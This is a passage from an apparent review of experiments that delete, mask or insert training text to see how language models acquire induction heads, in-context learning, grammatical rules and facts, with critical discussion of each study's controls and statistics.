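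One solution is to choose the head or checkpoint using some seeds and measure the effect using others. Heads in the same position can have different functions in different runs, so the choice has to be stated as a rule, such as "the head with the highest induction score in the reference model". Part of that head's high score is probably luck, so it will tend to score lower in any retrained model. The targeted run should therefore be compared with the random control, which has the same bias.

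### Dividing a budget

Suppose a team can afford 60 training runs and wants to know whether deleting high-influence text weakens an ability. One reasonable plan is:

| Part of the experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| 10% deleted: 10 seeds, each with an unchanged, a targeted and a random run | 30 |
| 18 more random deletions of 10%, all with the first seed | 18 |
| 1% and 25% deleted: 3 seeds, each with a targeted and a random run at both sizes | 12 |

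The ten pairs in the first row are the main test. Each seed gets a new random set. With ten pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the team has roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

The 18 extra deletions bring the number of random draws for the first seed to 19, just enough for a p-value of 0.05 if the targeted deletion does more harm than all of them. The extra draws are most useful when the deleted sets are small, since small random sets can differ a lot. With sets of 100,000 sentences, the team would do better to use these 18 runs for six more seeds in the main test.

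The last row gives a rough idea of how the effect grows with the amount deleted. With three pairs at each size, neither result can have a p-value below 1/8, so the team should decide beforehand to treat them as descriptive. Testing all three sizes equally would take seven runs per seed, including the one on unchanged data, so the budget would cover only eight seeds.

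## What have data interventions shown about induction heads and in-context learning?

Induction heads suit experiments on a small budget because they form within roughly the first 2,000 steps of a Pythia run and researchers can score them automatically at every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to trace these heads to particular training text and test the result by retraining. They used one seed for each model, but repeated the experiment at four model sizes and for a second kind of head.

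### Masking and repeating high-scoring text

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, following the official recipe but saving checkpoints more often. In each model they picked one strong induction head and one previous-token head. To score an induction head, they gave the model 100 sequences, each a random block of 8 to 20 tokens followed by a copy of itself. The score is the average share of attention that each token in the copy gives to the token that followed its first appearance. The formation window starts when this score rises above its early level of about 0.1 and ends when it levels off at 0.4 to 0.5.

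They calculated head-specific influence scores for every training sequence in the window, then used the highest-scoring sequences in two experiments. In the first, they masked the gradients of those sequences. In the second, they kept the originals and inserted an extra copy of each in a single burst. As controls, they masked or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

| Head and model | Window (steps) | Sequences scored | Masked | Inserted | Step of insertion |
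|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 900 |
| Induction, 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 800 |
| Induction, 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 700 |
| Induction, 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 9.8% | 12.2% | 600 |
| Previous-token, 14M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 500 |
| Previous-token, 31M | 0–1,099 | 1,126,400 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 800 |
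| Previous-token, 70M | 0–899 | 921,600 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 600 |
| Previous-token, 160M | 0–699 | 716,800 | 1.4% | 9.8% | 500 |

The paper gives the share of scored sequences used as 10% or less, but in one experiment it was 12.2%. Chen and colleagues inserted 100,000 of the 819,200 sequences they had scored for the 160M induction head. This shouldn't bias the comparison with random text, since they inserted the same amount of it. A burst of 100,000 sequences also adds about 98 batches to training, so only the run with random text gives a fair baseline.

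Masking the high-scoring sequences delayed or suppressed the formation of both kinds of head, while masking random sequences made almost no difference. Inserting copies of high-scoring sequences made the heads form sooner than inserting random text did. In most cases, however, all the conditions ended at similar levels.

The results mostly show how the data affect the speed at which induction heads form, although Chen and colleagues describe the masking as a test of necessity and the insertion as a test of sufficiency. When the high-scoring text was masked, the heads still formed, but later, so that text was not necessary for them to form. The insertions do not establish sufficiency either, because the rest of the corpus produces induction heads without them.

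In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score fell briefly after the insertion. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the heads were forming faster. The drop could also reflect disruption, which might be why natural text worked better when they spread it out.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, were able to prevent the induction circuit from forming, though in a model with only 3 million parameters. They chose which tokens to reweight by a different method. Starting from a trained model, they randomly varied the weights of one attention head at a time and recorded how the loss on each token responded. The susceptibility of head C for token y in context x is

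χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the weights of head C move. The table of susceptibilities for all heads and tokens contained a pattern that linked certain tokens to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet then trained new models, weighting those tokens differently from the start. Extra weight made the circuit form sooner, and reduced weight delayed or prevented it.

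### Why masking a tenth of the text only delays the heads

In the Pythia models, the top 10% of sequences accounted for about half of the total positive influence. Masking them left the other half, spread thinly over the remaining text, so a delay is roughly what one would expect from the scores.

The high-scoring sequences were also spread evenly through the window, although the head's score rises suddenly. To check whether timing mattered, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M run with high-scoring sequences from other stretches between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Replacements from every stretch worked better than random ones, by more than three standard errors. The sudden rise therefore doesn't seem to depend on special text appearing at that moment. Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of ordinary text accumulates steadily and that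 the head appears once the model has trained on enough tokens.

Induction heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the sequences, and gradients help to explain why. Random masking leaves about 51 active sequences in a batch of 1,024, and their average gradient points in the same direction as the full batch's, but with more noise. Masking the top-scoring tenth of sequences changes the direction because it removes the text that most strongly promotes copying.

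The 95% result also does not fit easily with the idea that a model needs a certain number of tokens. If it did, cutting the supply to a twentieth should greatly delay the heads. Chen and colleagues report only that the score still rose by a non-trivial amount, so there could still have been a considerable delay. The amount of text per step seems to matter in general. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation combining batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model.

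### Repetitive text, natural and synthetic

The highest-scoring sequences for the 14M model were extremely repetitive. They included XML settings files with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, as well as LaTeX, code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". In text like this, copying earlier text is often the best way to predict the next token.

Chen and colleagues also traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In these models, the top-ranked text tended to repeat a structure rather than exact tokens. Examples include alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and a list of different misspellings of one drug name. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the OLMo-2 models, so it is unknown whether removing such text would delay the formation of induction heads in models of that size.

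If repetition is what matters, artificial text with the same structure should also help. Chen and colleagues had the large language model DeepSeek-V3 describe the structure of the 14M model's 2,000 highest-scoring sequences as about 900 templates, then write programs that generate new text from each template. The table shows the induction score at the end of the window, with and without this text.

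| Model | Synthetic sequences added | Score without | Score with | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The gain is about 0.05 at every size, even though the 160M model received only a tenth as much synthetic text as the 14M model. The baseline model received no added text, so these figures alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the templates and how much from extra training.

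A larger test on the 14M model did include random text, alongside synthetic text and high-scoring natural text. Its 25 runs tested each kind in four amounts and on two schedules, plus one run with unchanged data. With up to 50,000 added sequences, synthetic text worked better than natural text, perhaps because every synthetic sequence is a clean example of the pattern. Natural text worked better at 100,000 sequences, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was because the synthetic templates had run out of variety.

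### How far the controls go

Chen and colleagues tested whether any repetitive text would have the same effect by inserting control text that matched the high-scoring text in domain, entropy (unpredictability), and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The high-scoring text had a larger effect.

This is good evidence that short repeated phrases don't fully explain the effect, but longer ones could. The XML files repeat blocks of hundreds of characters, and a control could match their pairs and triples without containing any such blocks. The reliability of the repetition may also matter, since Aoyama and colleagues found that both the frequency and the reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form. Chen and colleagues used this control only for insertions, so it is unclear whether masking equally repetitive text would delay the heads as much.

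In another check, text selected with a probe that measures only where the head attends, ignoring what it copies, had a weaker effect. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, therefore seem to help identify useful text.

A head can attend to the right token without helping the model predict it. Chen and colleagues checked for this in the 14M model by switching off the target head and measuring how far the correct token's logit fell on a copying task. The masked, unchanged and augmented runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the attention score.

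The evidence that these results replicate is weaker. Chen and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with different seeds, and the top-ranked sequences overlapped heavily. This shows that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show whether masking would have the same effect across training seeds. They retrained each model size with only one training seed, Pythia's own, and the paper doesn't state how many random sets of sequences they used.

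Agreement between model sizes partly makes up for this. If masking high-scoring text were no worse than masking random text, all four induction-head experiments would match the prediction by chance about one time in 16. The matching results for insertions and for previous-token heads make luck less likely, although these experiments share models and data, so they are not independent.

Scoring a single head can also be misleading. In the 14M model, the interventions changed any head's score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving like an induction head, while others grew stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute the function among redundant heads. A researcher who measured only the weakened head would conclude that the model had lost much of its copying ability, when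 other heads may have taken over. At 160M and above, it would be safer to measure all the heads together, along with the model's copying accuracy.

### From induction heads to in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also claim direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. They used a variant of Olsson and colleagues' measure, comparing the loss on the 500th token with the average loss on the first 50. Masking high-scoring text weakened the heads and worsened this measure, while inserting copies of such text strengthened the heads and improved it.

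The experiment does show that the text affects both the heads and the loss measure. To conclude that the heads caused the change in loss, we also have to assume that the text affects the loss only through the heads. Statisticians call this an exclusion restriction. Let ΔH be the change in the head score and ΔY the change in in-context learning. Then, if effects are roughly linear,

ΔY = b·ΔH + c

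where b is the effect of the heads on in-context learning and c is the effect of the text by every other route. Chen and colleagues measured ΔY and ΔH. Dividing one by the other gives b + c/ΔH, which equals b only if c is zero.

Suppose masking lowers the head score by 0.10 and reduces the benefit of context by 0.05. If the whole reduction comes through the heads, b is 0.5. If 0.03 of it comes through other routes, b is 0.2. If all of it comes through other routes, b is zero, but the head score and in-context learning would still fall together in every experiment.

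Repetitive text might also work in other ways, such as by teaching feed-forward layers to recognise common formats or by strengthening heads that match long phrases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot entirely preclude the presence of latent confounders". They are less cautious in their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, where they write that they found evidence that these circuits are directly responsible for a model's ability to learn new tasks from examples. But none of their in-context learning tests gave the model a new task with examples.

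Studies that switch off heads support part of the inference, because they change the heads while leaving the training text alone. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations in larger models nearly eliminated the ability to complete abstract patterns. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) switched off the strongest induction head in small models and compared the damage to a copying task with the damage from switching off each of 24 random heads. In Pythia-160M, the damage from switching off the induction head was 4.25 standard deviations above the random average. The effect was also significant in two other models, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

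The same researchers found that switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer did at least as much damage as switching off the head. Copying therefore depends on several components, including induction heads, and training text could have affected any of them.

Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, it doesn't show that the head's formation caused in-context learning to develop. In an older experiment, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a head could combine information from each token and the one before it, which meant that an induction head no longer needed a partner in an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it sooner. The training text stayed the same, so other effects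 of changing the text can't explain the result. The altered models may also have used the extra information in other ways, but this experiment is still stronger evidence for the causal link than one that changes the data.

A data experiment could test the exclusion restriction more directly by switching off the induction heads in both the targeted and the control model, then comparing in-context learning again. If the gap between the two models vanished, the text probably affected in-context learning through those heads. If the gap remained, the text must also have had an effect by another route. Researchers would have to switch off all the heads that copy, because copying shifted so readily to other heads in the 160M model.

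### A 2024 experiment with corrupted text

An older study did test models on tasks with worked examples. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models learn to use such examples by training on texts that contain pairs of phrases with a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". An exact repeat is a special case.

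To find these pairs, they took one gradient step on the earlier phrases in a text and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the last token of a later phrase. A large rise suggests that the phrases have something in common. They took the highest-scoring pairs, replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models on the result. As a control, they corrupted the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They tested several corruption rates, from 5% to 20% of the text.

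They then tested the models on nine tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Corrupting parallel structures reduced accuracy by an average of 51% across four model sizes, relative to clean training, while random corruption reduced it by about 2%. The table gives the results for the three larger models, in percentage points above guessing.

| Model | Clean text | Random tokens corrupted | Parallel structures corrupted |
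|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large (744M) | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Random corruption did not harm these three models, and two of them improved. The small average drop must therefore come entirely from the smallest model, whose performance fell by about 23%, judging from the averages. Even so, targeted corruption did far more harm than random corruption at every model size.

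Chen, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the models had become worse at the tasks themselves. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, models from the two corrupted arms performed about equally well, so the damage was mainly to their ability to learn a task from the prompt.

Exact repetition explained only part of the effect. When the researchers left pairs that ended in the same two tokens uncorrupted, accuracy still fell by 38%. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 82%, even though the text still contained the repeats that would seem most useful for copying. Corrupting tokens that depended on distant context but did not belong to parallel structures reduced average accuracy by only 17.5%.

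These figures do not measure how much in-context learning a model would lack if it had never seen parallel structures, because the GPT-2 models had already learned to use context before the experiment began. Masking the relevant tokens would have stopped further training on this skill, but the models would probably have kept most of it. Corrupting the tokens trains the models against it. If a model assigns a high probability to "2013" because of an earlier phrase and the text contains a random token instead, the loss is large, and the gradient update makes the model rely less on such patterns.

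Random corruption doesn't have the same effect, because earlier phrases didn't help to predict most of the tokens it corrupts. It controls for the amount of noise, but not for where the noise contradicts the model's predictions. A better control would corrupt tokens that are equally predictable for other reasons, such as the second half of a common phrase. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say that their method is more aggressive than leaving tokens out of the update, and that they chose it because they lacked the resources to train from scratch.

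### Training models without practice at copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained from scratch with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia design and removed the incentive to copy throughout training. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the same context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. In a text that mentions New York twice, for instance, the model is not trained to predict the second "York", but it can still read the word. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

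As a control, Şahin and colleagues masked the same number of random positions in each context for the first 5,000 steps. At that point, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the randomly masked model and 13.3% for the model without copying practice. Over the full training run, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads reached an induction score above 80%, compared with one in the model without copying practice.

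Şahin and colleagues tested this model on 34 in-context learning tasks that require working out an answer rather than copying it from the prompt, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%. It should have done much worse if in-context learning in general depended on induction heads forming in the usual way.

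In some of these tasks, the right answer appears among the examples, so copying can help. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the model without copying practice scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. This gap probably overstates the first model's ability. At the positions that counted in its training, the correct token never completed a repeated pair, so the model may have learned to avoid repetition, which helps in a test where no answer in the prompt is right. Consistent with this, 6 of its 10 strongest induction-like heads made the correct token less likely on the copying task, compared with 2 of 10 in the ordinary model.

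The near-tie on the standard test is better evidence, but the two models differed widely on individual tasks. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2% and the other model 9.4%, though the other model nearly made up the gap with smaller gains elsewhere. Copying therefore seems to matter a lot for some few-shot tasks and very little for others. The main results come from one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

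The experiment also helps interpret the loss measure that Chen and colleagues used. In the ordinary model, the advantage on later tokens jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the model without copying practice, it got worse over time, even though few-shot learning developed at about the same stage in both. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying can't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. The usual measure therefore mostly tracks copying. Chen and colleagues showed that repetitive text makes models better at copying sooner, and induction heads are plausibly the main mechanism.

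Strengthening the heads doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a random 20-token sequence followed by a copy of itself. There was about one exercise for every two natural passages at the start of training, and this fell to zero by the end. Models of the same size had the same training compute, and the results are averages over three seeds.

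At the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises produced strong induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more heads with some induction activity. They did not consistently improve scores on standard few-shot benchmarks, where averages stayed within a few tenths of a point of ordinary training. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 active induction heads, compared with 6 in the model trained with copying exercises, and did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

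Sabry and Belz then switched off the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, this cut the average score on the simple tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with copying exercises. Switching off the same number of random heads cut it by 4.0% and 2.6%. They suggest that the exercises create redundant heads, so the model relies less on any one head. These percentages are noisy, however. In the smallest natural-text model, switching off random heads raised the score by 17%.

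The exercises also replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text less well at every size. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with the exercises and 14.1 without them. Stronger copying may have helped few-shot learning slightly while the loss of natural text harmed it. Training another group of models with non-repeating random sequences in place of the exercises would help separate the two effects.

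## What have data interventions shown about grammar and factual knowledge?

Researchers can often guess which training text teaches a rule of grammar or a fact, whereas they needed influence scores to find the text that leads models to form induction heads. They would expect a model to learn a construction from sentences that contain it, and the capital of France from documents that mention both Paris and France. They can test this by deleting that text and training again. In many of these experiments the model keeps much of the ability, and the reason is hard to determine.

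### Deleting a construction by rule

In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues published *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They wrote rules to detect 15 grammatical phenomena in English Wikipedia, deleted every sentence that matched a given rule, and trained new models. Individual rules matched from fewer than one sentence in 10,000 to about 18% of the corpus. According to Dai and colleagues, who reused the rules, the deletions generally had modest effects. This suggests that models learn about a construction partly from indirect evidence, meaning informative sentences that don't contain it, though the experiment could not identify which sentences those were.

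*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied one unusual English construction, "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. It appears 2,448 times in the paper's 100-million-word corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances. A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of items. Models trained without any detected example still passed 47%, averaged over three seeds.

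Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as separate coin flips. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above that too. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on a corpus where they had replaced every example of the construction with an impossible word order ("five beautiful a days"). Those models passed only 37% of tests on the impossible order, despite having trained on it. Something else in ordinary English must therefore support the real construction.

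The researchers suspected that models learn the construction with help from phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Deleting either kind of phrase, along with the construction itself, made models assign considerably lower probability to new examples of the construction. As a control, they deleted more than nine times as many random utterances, which lowered the probability less. In every condition, they repeated other text to keep the total number of tokens the same.

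### The Yale study of indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources they had thought of. Dai and colleagues, at Yale University, used influence scores to search for indirect evidence without choosing possible sources in advance. They used the 2024 rules to leave out direct examples before picking the 60,000 sentences to delete. They calculated the scores from 307 to 462 sentence pairs per phenomenon and tested the retrained models on 18,416 other pairs.

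Besides the matched random control, the experiment had two further arms. One deleted the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar in vocabulary to the test pairs. The other deleted 60,000 random sentences that did contain the construction. Only five phenomena had enough direct examples of the construction for this arm. The table gives average accuracy over five models, in percent. Its rows are sorted by how much further accuracy fell after deleting indirect evidence than after matched random deletion.

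| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random deleted | BM25 deleted | Direct deleted | Indirect deleted | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives in "It's herself who..." | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | | 6.3 | 44.4 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Quantifiers such as "more than" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| "Ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | | 3.7 | 29.3 |
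| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| "Ever" after "not" | 76.9 | 74.8 | 73.5 | | 57.4 | 17.4 |
| "Him" or "himself" across clauses | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | | 61.7 | 16.2 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
| "She" or "herself" as subject | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 | | 82.7 | 11.7 |
| Verb agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 9.7 |
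| "This" or "these" with a noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| "This" or "these" with an adjective and noun | 86.3 | 86.0 | 85.6 | | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| Passives | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 | 5.8 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.7 | | 92.4 | 4.4 |
| Simple verb agreement | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 3.2 |

The extra drop hardly changed when Dai and colleagues compared the models at other points in training. For two phenomena, they also deleted only the top 20,000 sentences, a third of the original number. This produced about 60% of the drop, as one would expect if the highest-ranking sentences matter most. The five models differed only in their initial weights, so the experiment did not test whether the result depends on the order of the data.

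Deleting the sentences retrieved by BM25 gave results within two points of the random control for 13 of the 15 phenomena. Shared vocabulary therefore does not explain the effect, but this was not a very demanding test of that explanation, because the search used every word in the test pairs, and most of those words are incidental names and nouns unrelated to the grammatical rule.

More surprisingly, deleting 60,000 direct examples, which contain the construction, did less harm than deleting 60,000 indirect ones, which don't, for all five phenomena. Dai and colleagues drew the direct examples at random but took the indirect ones from the top of a ranking, so the experiment compares average direct examples with the best indirect ones and doesn't show that direct examples teach less. Direct examples were also more common near the top of the full ranking than in the corpus. For example, sentences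 with a quantifier after "there" made up about 1% of the corpus but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences for that phenomenon.

Many direct examples also stayed in the corpus. The deletion removed only 13% of the direct examples of verb agreement across a phrase such as "of lights", and accuracy barely changed. It removed 87% of those for agreement across a relative clause, and accuracy fell 7.4 points below the random control, the largest drop of the five. A fairer test would delete the highest-ranking direct examples, or all of them.

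Deleting the selected sentences lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on other phenomena in the same grammatical family and by 0.4 on unrelated phenomena. The selected sentences also tended to share structure with the construction. Dai and colleagues broke each rule into its structural conditions and measured what share of them a sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this was possible, indirect evidence scored 1.3 to 62 times as high as matched random sentences, with a median of 4.7. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported agreement in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The supporting sentence has the reflexive and the plural subject but no relative clause.

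Some of this evidence is less indirect than the name suggests. For three phenomena (simple verb agreement, passives, and "this" or "these" with a noun), the rules catch a construction only when it contains words from the test. A sentence with "those products" counts as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and plural nouns because "products" is not one of the test words. For these phenomena, the experiment shows only that models generalise from some words to others, not that they learn a construction from different constructions. Dai and colleagues also did not check a sample by hand for direct examples that the rules had missed.

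### Why weakly learned rules fell furthest

The deletion tended to hurt performance more on phenomena where the original models were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Dai and colleagues suggest that barely learned phenomena depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface patterns.

Part of this may be due to how accuracy is measured, since a pair counts as correct however small the model's margin. If a deletion lowers every margin by 1, few answers change when most margins are around 5, but nearly all of them flip when most margins are between 0 and 1. The same shift in the model's predictions can therefore cause a small drop in accuracy for a well-learned rule and a huge one for a weakly learned rule. The influence scores add to this difference because they are higher for sentences that help with low-margin pairs. Ranking phenomena by their drop in accuracy is therefore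 a poor way to tell which depend most on indirect evidence.

The lowest scores in the table are also too low to mean only that the models lost a rule, since a model with no preference would pass about half the pairs. After the deletion, models passed 6.3% of the "It's herself who..." pairs and 3.7% of the questions with "ever", so they consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Each of these two tests uses a single template, so a shift in preference for one word order could flip almost all of its pairs at once. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for weakly learned phenomena, the deletion may only change preferences about the templates. The drops for well-learned rules, such as the fall from 94% to 86% for "this" and "these" with a noun, are smaller but easier to interpret as damage to grammar.

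"Ever" after "only" doesn't fit the pattern. The original models passed 82% of these pairs, yet the extra drop was 42 points. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can score well on a test even when its knowledge is fragile, and that deleting training data then exposes the fragility.

### When indirect evidence fails to teach

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added evidence instead of deleting it. They invented words, placed each in up to 100 training sentences, and tested whether a small model had learned the word's grammar. To teach that an invented noun is feminine, for example, they used three kinds of evidence:

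- the test sentence itself, such as "[word] has devoted herself";
- the same structure with different words, such as "[word] is painting herself";
- a different structure, such as "[word] judges her work".

The first kind generally worked, though more slowly for some phenomena than others. The second worked for about half of the seven phenomena, and the third rarely worked. For transitive verbs, more examples of the third kind sharply reduced accuracy. The invented verb came last in those examples ("every lion hunts what no prey can [word]"), so the model apparently learned that nothing follows the verb.

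The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Oba and colleagues tested whether a few dozen indirect examples are enough to teach a model the properties of a new word, while the deletion studies tested whether a model can learn a general pattern, with familiar words, from the rest of a corpus. The invented words also gave the model unusually little information, since each was a single artificial token without a plural ending. When Oba and colleagues instead used invented words with ordinary spelling and endings, models scored 81% to 91% on three kinds of agreement before training on any example of the words.

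Their result still gives a reason to doubt the deletion studies. If models are poor at using indirect evidence, they may pass tests after a deletion because the filter missed some direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues raise this possibility. Filtering their own larger corpora reduced accuracy on most constructions to chance or below.

### Removing the documents behind a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues took their simplest facts from 12 relations, such as capital cities and the makers of products. Each of their retraining experiments on OLMo 2 targeted between 62 and 367 of these facts. When they replaced only the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, the model kept much of its accuracy. Accuracy fell to about what the model would get by always giving the most common answer when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

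Accuracy on untargeted facts still barely changed, but this larger intervention removed nearly all text about France, not just text that might reveal its capital. The model may have failed because it had too little information about the names, even if no particular document had taught it the fact.

Nadkarni and colleagues took documents that mentioned both halves of a fact and moved them from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then got more of these facts right, though not all of them. It would have trained on the documents soon anyway, so the experiment measures how much sooner it learned the facts.

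For exam-style questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents per question that ranked highest in a search. The table gives percent accuracy on questions the original model had just learned. The last column shows how much of the model's advantage over the baseline of always choosing the most common answer remained after the BM25 replacement, calculated as (accuracy after − baseline) / (accuracy before − baseline).

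| Questions | Model | Unchanged text | Neural search | BM25 | Baseline | Advantage surviving BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 26.9 | 78% |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 57.1 | 46.8 | 26.9 | 34% |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 27.6 | 70% |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 | 75% |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 25.0 | 36% |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 25.0 | 46% |

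Between a third and four-fifths of the advantage remained. This share did not vary clearly with model size, and some of the figures are based on few questions (only 47 to 50 for OpenBookQA). In exploratory tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference, so the remaining advantage probably did not come from documents just below the cutoff in the search results.

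The gender-bias experiment tested whether the model could identify which person a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Nadkarni and colleagues selected sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped the stereotyped pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions and retrained the model. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank for both model sizes and for both male- and female-stereotyped professions, but some bias remained.

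The reduction was larger in the 1-billion-parameter model, which was also more biased to begin with. The evidence from the larger model is thin, with 29 pairs for male-stereotyped professions and 18 for female-stereotyped ones. The swap also changed every matching pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the person with the profession. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents about other professions would show whether the link to the profession matters or changing the overall balance of pronouns is enough.

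### Facts learned in another language

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with a fuller set of controls, which tested whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English, continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts. To test this, they had to make sure that the model could not learn the facts from the Persian text.

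For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four wrong ones. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian poet. In the easier version, they were answers picked at random from other questions of the same type.

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy, close alternatives | Accuracy, random alternatives |
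|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with both halves of a fact deleted | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences naming the subject deleted | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

The random control kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer, and its result almost matched the full corpus's, so the amount of deleted text does not explain the other drops. Deleting sentences that contain both the subject and the answer of a fact removed only about a third of what the model had gained from Persian training, while deleting every sentence that names the subject removed about two-thirds.

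Accuracy fell further with the neutral sentences, which kept the subject's name in the corpus without the facts. They should have raised accuracy if the model had failed only because the name was missing from its Persian training data. Oji and colleagues suggest that repetitive sentences about a name may weaken what the model learned about it in English, or that duplicated text may harm the model in general.

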